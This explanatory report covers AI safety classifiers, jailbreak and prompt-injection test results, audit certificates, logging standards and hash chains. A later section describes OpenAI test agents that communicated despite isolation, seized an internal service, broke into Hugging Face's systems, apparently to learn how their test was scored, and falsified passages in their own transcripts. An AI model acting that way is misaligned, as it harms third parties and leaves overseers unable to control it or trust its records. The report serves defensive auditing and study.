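Developers of language models mostly rely on trained classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe one such system, built by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers first listed permitted and restricted topics. On chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example requests and answers for each topic, which were translated and reworded to add variety. The researchers used these examples to train one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. The output classifier gives a new score after every token and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Without examples of permitted topics, a classifier might block harmless requests, such as a pupil's chemistry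 homework.

Classifiers that check questions and answers separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. For example, "Heat it gently for an hour" could refer to soup or to a dangerous chemical, depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in light of the question. This requires a larger model to read every answer, and it used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

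To reduce the cost, they added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model has already computed while writing its answer:

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of internal values, w and b are learned in training, and σ turns any number into a probability. A probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token on one open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

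A single odd word could easily trigger a false alarm, so the researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in operation. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2. Without averaging, the probe would give the high-scoring token a 99.97% probability of harm. The average score is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.

The probe checks every exchange and sends only those it flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of exchanges in real traffic, to the exchange classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag leads only to a second check. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Together, the probe and classifier caught more recorded attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Under the German catalogue, developers who combine safeguards should provide this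 kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same attacks they used for this comparison, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

### What the classifiers catch and what they cost

In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues' classifier system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more ordinary requests than the later version. The researchers had not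 shown that any single version could both withstand months of human attack and be comfortable to use.

That test also exposed a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Even a perfect detector gives little protection if the system keeps sending text for several sentences after a flag, so an auditor should test whether the system stops the answer as well as whether the classifier flags it.

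Cunningham and colleagues measured attacks, refusals and cost for the same systems. Their testers looked for a single method that would get a guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is a method that got answers to more than five of those questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Cost relative to the older system |
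|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older one adds about a quarter, as it did in 2025. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. Some of these will have been real attacks, so the share of requests wrongly refused is below 0.05%. That share may be higher for chemists and biologists, however, because the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

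The evidence that the newest system is the hardest to beat is weaker than it looks in the table. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the three newer systems as a group improve on the oldest is stronger, since testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and about 19 would be expected at the oldest system's rate. The questions and rewards also changed between tests, so attempts against different systems aren't strictly comparable. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

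Independent tests support the claim that such defences make attacks harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks systems in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get the first system to reliably answer forbidden questions about biology, and over 7 hours for the second. A novice would probably need far longer. But the experts eventually succeeded against every system they had tested.

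The extra protection was also very uneven. Simple, widely available methods still worked against some recent systems, and a system that resisted questions about biological weapons for hours could be much weaker on other topics. More capable models weren't noticeably more robust, since differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the variation mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A hospital therefore can't assume that its letter reader will resist prompt injection just because the same model has strong protections against revealing weapons information.

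### Prompt injection in agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by opening web pages, editing files or changing a patient's place in a queue. It has to read material from strangers, which often contains legitimate instructions. "Please see this patient urgently" is a normal sentence in a referral letter. A detector has to distinguish a doctor's request to the hospital from an attempt to control the software, and a list of suspicious phrases isn't enough for this because the same sentence could be either.

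Developers therefore combine several defences. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes a browser agent with two layers of defence. Probes inspect the agent's inputs, and a classifier checks its planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. In the hospital, the second layer could stop the agent from marking a patient as urgent without support from the medical findings, even if the hidden instruction went unnoticed. Microsoft also uses several layers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, including spotlighting, which separates untrusted material from the rest of what the model reads.

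The success rate of an attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers of that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

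1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

or 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real figure after a hundred was much lower, presumably because some situations are far easier to exploit than others. An auditor can't calculate what a patient attacker will achieve from the result of a single attempt, and has to test it.

The table shows this for two Claude models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The testers made 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browsing scenario. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

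| Task and model | Successful attempts, model alone | Broken scenarios, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Broken scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
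| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In coding, only 0.56% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying broke about a third of the scenarios. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure alone. The safeguards helped most in browsing, where they cut the number of broken scenarios for the older model from 81 to one. This is good evidence for layered defences, but it covers only the combination, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributed or whether the two fail independently, as Anthropic says they do.

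Even a result of 0 broken scenarios out of 129 doesn't mean the agent is immune. If the scenarios were a random sample, the share that an attacker could break with ten attempts might still be as high as 2.3%. But Anthropic chose the scenarios and ran them in its own product. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. That admission is compatible with the result because it concerns all future attacks, not just the ones Anthropic tested.

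Results also depend on how much the attacker has practised on the target. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. But in its own coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 in the same scenarios. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better. A programme of live attacks by outsiders was still in preparation. In other ways, though, the test was harsher than real life, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact situation in advance and risks discovery with every attempt.

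Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. On a Gray Swan benchmark in the system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card excludes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because Gray Swan collected the attacks in a competition that included it. A model can look worse than others simply because attackers practised on it.

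An auditor also can't judge protection by counting safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agents, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards made almost no difference, though they would have earned full credit on a checklist. *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, 2026) uses documentation to score eight language-model systems on the share of listed security requirements they meet. All eight started below 40% and rose above 60% once Ekeh added suitable controls to the assessment. Such scores can help a developer find gaps, but they don't measure how well the controls would withstand an attack.

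Large numbers of successful attacks are equally hard to interpret on their own. AISI reports that a test of agents, run with Gray Swan, identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. To judge whether any particular agent is well defended, an auditor would also need the number of attempts and a breakdown by system.

### What an audit can certify

An auditor can certify what result a specified attacker achieved, with a specified amount of effort, against a particular version of a system on a particular date. A claim such as "detects 98% of attacks" omits the attacker, the effort, the version and the date.

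The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that helps to fill in the first part. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by when they occur in the system's life. Two auditors who use its categories can at least tell whether they tested the same thing. The three levels of attacker knowledge that Carlini and Wagner used are a practical scale. The taxonomy doesn't specify how strong the attacker should be. The draft European cybersecurity standard has a clause on the attacker's knowledge, but it may still let the vendor choose the attacker's strength.

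A certificate for the hospital's letter reader could contain these entries, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the system mark a patient as urgent without medical grounds |
| Access | Can send letters, but can't change the software |
| Knowledge | Knows which detector the hospital uses and how it was trained, but not its parameters |
| Effort | Four professional testers, 80 hours in total, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios |
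| Result | 9 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, in 2 of 40 scenarios |
| False alarms | 6 of 3,000 ordinary letters |
| Tested system | Versions of the model, prompt and detector; threshold; tools available |
| Date | September 2026 |

The auditor should normally assume that the attacker knows about the detector, because staff move between companies and vendors describe their products in sales brochures. Testers who know all its parameters would be better still, since a system that withstands them doesn't depend on secrecy. The false alarm figure has to come from the same version and threshold as the attack results. Otherwise a vendor could pass the attack test with a strict setting, then relax it for daily use. As with unfamiliar images, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, so the hospital also needs to decide who reads the flagged letters.

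The certificate should lapse when the vendor changes the model, the prompt, the detector or its threshold, or when the agent gets new tools or works in a new setting. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at prompt injection in a constrained coding environment, as VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. A certificate based on the coding test would have been badly misleading for the graphical interface.

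An unchanged system also needs retesting, because attackers improve. By July, the newer Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios without safeguards. A stronger attacker is at least as likely an explanation as a weaker model or other differences between the two tests. No study establishes how long a result stays valid, but six months seems a generous limit for a language-model agent. The auditor should also suspend the certificate if somebody publishes an attack that works on a similar system, until the vendor shows that the attack fails on this one.

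## What should an AI system log, and have logs helped to explain failures?

When an error or an attack gets past the other controls, the log is often the only way to find out what happened. To make this possible, it must record the settings and human decisions at the time as well as the system's answers. In the best-documented AI incident of summer 2026, investigators reconstructed thousands of actions from logs. But staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, and the activity had continued.

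### The record of one X-ray

The bedside image that arrived at 02:14 sets off several events, from the input check to the radiologist's decision nine minutes later. The system writes an entry for each and joins them under one case number. With invented values, the complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Case 7,315; entries 48,211 to 48,214 |
| Time | 02:14:07 on 3 October 2026, with the time zone |
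| Versions | Model 4.2, input check 1.8, calibration correction 3 |
| Settings | Confidence threshold 80%; input check flags scores above 0.95 |
| Input | Reference to the stored image, with a digital fingerprint of it |
| Input check | Score 0.93, not flagged |
| Output | "Routine", 64% confidence |
| Fallback | Sent to the radiologist on duty; on her screen at 02:14:12 |
| Human decision | Opened at 02:20; changed to "urgent" at 02:23 |

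Each possible reason that a radiologist found the collapsed lung two days late would leave a different trace in such a record. A score just under the input check's limit suggests that the check let through an image it should have stopped. A label of "routine" with 96% confidence suggests that the model was overconfident, and a threshold of 60% suggests that an engineer changed it. The record would also show whether a doctor opened the image and left the label unchanged, but not why. To learn the doctor's reasons, the hospital needs a field for them in the record, or an interview while the doctor still remembers the night.

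Logging the score of 0.93 is more useful than logging only "not flagged". If the hospital has all the scores from last month, it can work out how many more images the check would have flagged at a limit of 0.90, without running anything again.

The log should also include important events that aren't tied to a particular image. When an engineer changes the threshold or installs a new model, the log should show who did it, when, and the old and new values.

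An AI agent needs a longer record because it acts in many steps. Suppose the hospital's agent reads a referral letter, looks up the patient and moves her up the queue. If the log holds only the letter and the new place in the queue, nobody can tell whether the agent relied on the medical findings or on a hidden instruction. The hospital also needs a record of every tool call with its inputs and results, the permissions the agent had at that moment, and any messages it exchanged with other agents. Each agent should have its own identity. If fifty agents share one login, the patient database's log will show that the login changed the queue, but not which agent used it.

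The 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also warns that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity, and that multi-agent systems are still a subject of research.

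### Which events would the standards require?

The two draft standards on logging leave vendors to choose most of the events to log, based on their own risk analysis. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international draft provides the technical groundwork and the European one connects it to the EU AI Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the November 2025 version of the international draft, calls risk the "primary driver" of logging. The vendor has to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of these are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log. For the hospital, one hazard is that a collapsed lung goes unnoticed until morning. This could happen because the image was unsuitable, the label was wrong, somebody had lowered the threshold, or the alert never reached the radiologist. The vendor would then look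 for events that reveal each of these causes. The system may also be able to detect its processor's temperature, but this has little to do with the hazard and probably doesn't need to be logged.

The draft groups the triggers for an entry under three headings:

- Operation covers software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring covers adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the application domain, and drift.
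- Human oversight covers what people do, such as overriding an output.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, severity and the state of the system as contents of log entries. It also lists how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks, notifications and recovery. If part of the software crashes and the confidence figure goes missing, the log would show whether the fallback activated.

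Errors are poor triggers for logging the failures that matter most, though. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, which includes a wrong "routine" label, but the system doesn't detect that the label is wrong when it produces it. In the invented test of 1,000 X-rays, the 80% threshold left 31 of the 60 wrong labels unread. The hospital would have no record of those 31 if it logged only fallbacks and software errors, so it has to log ordinary cases as well.

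The draft lets the vendor choose how precise timestamps are, based on the type of event and its role, and recommends that entries appear in the order the events happened. But if the clock on the radiologist's workstation runs ten minutes slow, the combined log will show her opening the image at 02:10, before it arrived.

Where applicable, vendors must also explain and justify how they decided which events are relevant, which they log, how accurate the timestamps are, and what limits storage and privacy impose. They also specify what the system does when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. This last item is easy to overlook. The system could stop reading X-rays, overwrite its oldest entries or carry on without a log. A hospital might reasonably prefer that it carry on without a log overnight, provided that somebody gets an alert.

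The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), defines an event broadly to include an expected change that does not occur. If no image arrives from the portable machines all night, that is an event, and it may mean that a cable has come loose. A system that writes an entry only when an image arrives can't record this, so it also needs to log regularly that it is running and waiting. The vendor must choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, then use the characteristics of each hazardous situation to determine which extra requirements apply.

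For hazards, the logging draft relies on a third document, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, under which providers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. The log can therefore be only as good as the risk analysis. If the vendor never considered that an engineer might lower the threshold, it has no reason to log the change, and the log will still match the risk analysis. So the auditor should read the risk analysis first and look for missing hazards.

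The international draft's introduction acknowledges part of this problem, saying that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which helps with later failures but not the first one. Logging a reference to the original image gives some protection, because the hospital can still check last month's images for pacemakers even if nobody thought of pacemakers when designing the log.

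Hospitals may already keep audit trails for electronic health records, which could supplement the AI log. CEN's draft on such trails, *Health informatics* (2026), aims to make all actions on personal health information traceable across different systems. An audit trail could show who opened an image and when, while the AI log shows what label that person saw. The hospital can match the two records only if both use the same case number.

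### How a hash chain reveals tampering

After a serious failure, the people who keep the log may be the ones with most reason to change it. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, the digital fingerprint in the table above. The same data always give the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that give it too. In a hash chain, each entry's code covers the new record and the code before it:

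hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together.

In a simplified example, each record is only a confidence figure. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the confidence and dividing by 997. The starting hash is zero. The second image had a confidence of 64%, but the fallback failed and nobody opened the image until morning. Somebody then changes the 64 to 84 so that the system seems to have had no reason to alert the radiologist.

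| Record | True confidence | Hash | Confidence after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 64 | 18 | 84 | 38 |
| 3 | 91 | 649 | 91 | 272 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 38 but finds 18 in the log, so something is wrong. If the forger replaces the 18 with 38, the third hash no longer matches. With the toy function, a forger could easily find an altered entry that gives the same hash, because there are only 997 possible results, whereas SHA-256, a common real function, has 2²⁵⁶.

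A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every later hash. An ordinary laptop can rebuild the hashes for a year's 120,000 X-rays in about a second, and the new chain will be consistent. The operator can also cut off the last fifty entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the operator's control, such as the auditor or another company. If the auditor received 649 and the log now ends in 272, the operator can't deny that the log was changed. The auditor needs to store only one short code, which reveals practically nothing about the patients. But a record is protected only after a hash that covers it has been sent. If the hospital sends a hash every midnight, someone can rewrite the 02:14 record undetected for almost 22 hours. Sending one every hour would reduce this to less than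 an hour.

Even with frequent handovers, a chain does not prove that everything was logged. If the software never wrote an entry for an image, there is nothing for the chain to protect, and if it wrote a false one, the chain preserves the falsehood. To check for gaps, the auditor needs a second source. The X-ray machines keep their own counts, so if they took 10,000 images and the log has 9,970 cases, 30 are missing. The auditor can also draw images at random from the archive and look for them in the log. If the log lacks 1% of cases, 300 images will include at least one missing case about 95% of the time, since

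1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The international draft requires organisations to identify what is needed to protect the log's integrity, and mentions tamper checks as an option. Whether a log needs a hash chain depends on who could gain from changing it. A vendor that may have to defend itself after a death needs one, but a department that uses its log only to tune the threshold probably doesn't.

### Privacy, storage and the right to delete

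With one kilobyte of text per image, the hospital's log grows by only about 10 megabytes a month. If each image takes 10 megabytes, storing copies in the log would add 100 gigabytes a month, so the sample record has a reference to the image instead. The reference is useful only if the archive keeps the image for as long as the log is kept, and if the hospital can reproduce any cropping or contrast adjustment that the software made before passing the image to the model.

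A hospital could save storage space by logging one ordinary case in ten. That would be enough to notice drift, but if a patient complained about a particular night, there would be a 90% chance that the record didn't exist. The international draft lets the vendor choose how often to log inputs and outputs, as long as the frequency is feasible and sufficient to manage the risk. It gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack. For a system whose errors harm individual patients, the space saved by sampling doesn't seem worth the missing records.

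Privacy is a harder problem than space. A log detailed enough to reconstruct the case of the collapsed lung has to identify the patient, and a record of a language model's inputs may contain entire referral letters. The vendor can look for drift without patients' names, so the hospital can send it records labelled with patient codes and keep the key. According to VDE's summary of the draft, the operator's rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

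The log also monitors staff by recording how often each radiologist overrides the system and how long they take to open a flagged image. A hospital may be tempted to use these records to rank its radiologists. Radiologists who expect this may hesitate to disagree with the AI label, which would weaken the oversight that the log is supposed to support.

Deleting one patient's record from a hash chain breaks every later link. Developers can avoid this by keeping the personal data outside the chain and only a hash of the data inside, so that the hospital can delete the data and leave the chain intact. A plain hash of a date of birth offers little protection, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and anybody can hash them all. The developer should therefore add a secret random number to the data before hashing, and delete the number along with the data.

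### Can investigators run the case again?

With the stored image and the saved model, an engineer can usually rerun an X-ray and get nearly the same confidence, but even a small difference can matter near a cutoff. Suppose a system sends X-rays to a radiologist when its confidence is below 80%. If an image originally scored 79.99% and scores 80.01% when rerun on different hardware, it will look as though the image should have skipped the radiologist.

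Such differences arise because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine rounds every result to the nearest ten. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 10 and then 1,010. Real machines round far more finely, but a neural network performs billions of additions, and many machines do them in an order that depends on what else they are processing.

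Language models are harder to replay because they normally generate text partly at random. Even if a developer logs the random seed, a tiny rounding difference may change which of two almost equally likely words is selected, and the rest of the answer then diverges. An agent's environment also changes, so the web page it read may be gone and the queue will contain different patients.

The log therefore has to store what the model produced and what each tool returned. Investigators can then replay the case with the stored tool results in place of live ones and vary one thing at a time. If the letter agent marks the patient as urgent in 30 of 100 reruns, and in none after investigators remove a suspicious sentence from the letter, that sentence is very likely the cause. Reruns are good evidence of what the agent tends to do, but investigators need the original record to establish what it did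 that night.

### How much do developers log?

In *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023) examined 110 open-source projects and found fewer logging statements than earlier studies had found in conventional software. Developers placed most of these statements in model training code and in parts of the program that don't involve machine learning. They logged mainly to keep track of data and models.

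These records are for the developer's own work, so they help an engineer see why training failed but don't show whether a radiologist received an alert. The study also has limited bearing on hospitals, because a commercial operator may log through separate infrastructure that doesn't appear in the source code, and an open-source project may never have been used with patients. It supports only the conclusion that developers don't automatically produce the kind of log an auditor needs.

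Even basic figures on AI agents are hard to find because developers publish few operating records. Most of what outsiders know about agents comes from investigations after failures.

### What the Hugging Face records revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies investigated, and three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour. Their accounts are the best available evidence of how logs can help investigate AI agents.

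Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacking AI agents took over four and a half days (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). It found them in logs from a code sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own platform's logs. Much of the material was encrypted. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with openly available AI models, but the number of actions it couldn't recover is unknown.

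Comparing separate records also identified the source of the break-in, with less doubt than either company's log alone would have left. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

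OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

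The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so the researchers could also study motives, which they could not have learned from a record of network connections. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test's automated scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's report instead describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The two sides had overlapping records and still disagreed, so even a very detailed log leaves room for interpretation.

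### What was missing or unreliable

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. They had to reconstruct timestamps, which may be slightly wrong, and could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. The logs contained far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

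The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts (some 90), at least one passage misrepresented what the agent had done, though the researchers saw this only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they concern different records or periods. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved the false passages. A second log of the commands the computer actually ran, written by software the agent can't influence, is better protection.

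OpenAI decided what the outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outsiders' remit covered 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the remit began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The remit did not include how OpenAI investigated the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

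The researchers' access improved over three visits. The first lasted two days. On the second, they asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together and ran more experiments. They then noted in a report that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the third visit. This reflects well on OpenAI, but it also shows how much an outside investigation depends on what the operator chooses to share. Auditors need to know how the logs they receive were selected, and ideally should select the logs themselves.

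The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since set out what a proper investigation should establish. Any good log should include some of this information, such as which models took part and which safeguards were active. Investigators also need the saved model, to test whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances, and records of the model's training, to trace the behaviour to its origin. OpenAI had kept such records. It searched millions of past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the main model involved, which a log started when the system went into service would have missed.

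### Keeping a log and reading it

The dates in OpenAI's report show that the records existed long before anybody understood them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Relative to the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---:|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the tests; on-call staff advised that stopping them wasn't necessary | 14 days before |
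| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | 6 days before |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face began | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in | 9 days after |

OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people investigated both. After the second, they fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice the signs and to act on them. More logging would probably not have changed much, because the problem was that nobody connected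 the three warnings and stopped the tests.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was. The staff saw these alerts among many others, and a company that stopped work at every odd event would get little done. Still, the second alert alone showed that agents had taken control of a service, which was a strong reason to find out what else they were doing before restarting.

OpenAI has since expanded the automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI states that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but developers can easily build a monitor that catches an incident they already know about. The claim would be more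 convincing if OpenAI also reported how many false alarms the monitoring raises in an ordinary week and how it performed in a test on an incident the developers hadn't seen.

The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. A doctor who spent three minutes on every record would need 500 hours a month, so the hospital has to decide which entries somebody reads, how soon, and what that person may do. Entries about threshold changes and failed alerts should reach a person the same day, while a monthly sample is enough for routine cases. An auditor can test this by arranging a harmless fault, such as an unannounced threshold change in a test copy connected to the real alarm system, and measuring how long someone with the authority to stop the system takes to react.

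### Does logging lead to better outcomes?

No published study appears to have compared AI systems with and without logging to test whether logs reduce harm or help people explain failures correctly. The case for logging depends on reasoning and individual incidents. In the Hugging Face case, it is hard to imagine how anyone could have attributed 17,600 actions to OpenAI's agents without records. It is less clear whether the logs reduced the harm, since OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended.

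Published incidents also make logs seem more helpful than they are, because failures in systems that keep no useful record rarely become well known. Those failures may never be discovered, or may end in a report that the cause cannot be determined.

It would not be very difficult to test fairly whether a full log helps investigators. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of the hospital's system, such as a lowered threshold, poor performance on toddlers or an alert that never arrives. They would give one group of investigators the full log and another only the images and labels, then measure how often and how quickly each group finds the right cause. By removing one field at a time, they could also find out which entries are useful enough to justify the storage they need and the privacy risk they create.

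## How thorough are audits in practice, and why do they often stop at documents?

Audits based on catalogues seem to treat uncertainty estimates, input checks and logs superficially, though there is little public evidence. One group of researchers has described an attempt to certify a real system, a certification company has listed the mistakes it typically finds, and an academic team has described a scheme it built with a certifier. None of these accounts includes a measured result for any of the three controls.

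Such measurements may exist unpublished, because auditors often promise their clients confidentiality. The complaint doesn't fit the testing of large language models, where outside experts such as AISI's have spent hours attacking systems and published how long they took to succeed. These experts measured how well the defences worked, whereas a catalogue audit can end with a judgement on whether the documents are good enough.

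### An attempt to certify an art installation

RIOT is a film by the artist Karen Palmer whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expressions. The viewer stands in front of a screen showing a dangerous riot while a webcam captures their face at intervals, and software called EmoPy classifies the expression. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify EmoPy using the German catalogue. They chose it because its code was open, its documentation looked good, and emotion recognition can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

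The development team had not built the system with certification in mind and had since moved on. The lead developer answered questions, but no one could write missing documents or fix faults. The researchers therefore used articles and videos as documentation and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions. For example, the developers had not disclosed which trained model ran in the installation, so the researchers assumed that it was EmoPy's standard network and that it recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise. They judged its performance by combining tables of right and wrong answers that the developers had published.

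They rated transparency and "safety and security" as low risk and the other four dimensions as medium risk. To keep the work manageable, they then examined only reliability and fairness. They judged that the system could be certifiable for reliability if its documentation and testing improved. It failed on fairness because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how to compare them.

The audit largely left out the three controls. Of the 56 relevant measures counted earlier in the German catalogue, 29 concern functional safety or integrity and availability, including fallbacks and security logging. The low rating for safety and security excluded all 29. The six auditability measures, which include most other logging, were also outside the two dimensions examined. The remaining 21 measures cover uncertainty, unsuitable inputs and robustness. For these, Autischer and colleagues report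 that robustness testing was missing, but they give no separate verdict on whether the system's confidence was calibrated or whether the system could detect a face it wasn't built for.

The low ratings are reasonable for an art installation, where a wrong answer only changes the plot. They would be hard to defend for ChestLink, a product approved in the EU that automatically reports chest X-rays it classifies as normal. The case shows that one early rating, which the developer normally makes, can remove a whole control from an audit, but not that an auditor would ignore logging in a hospital.

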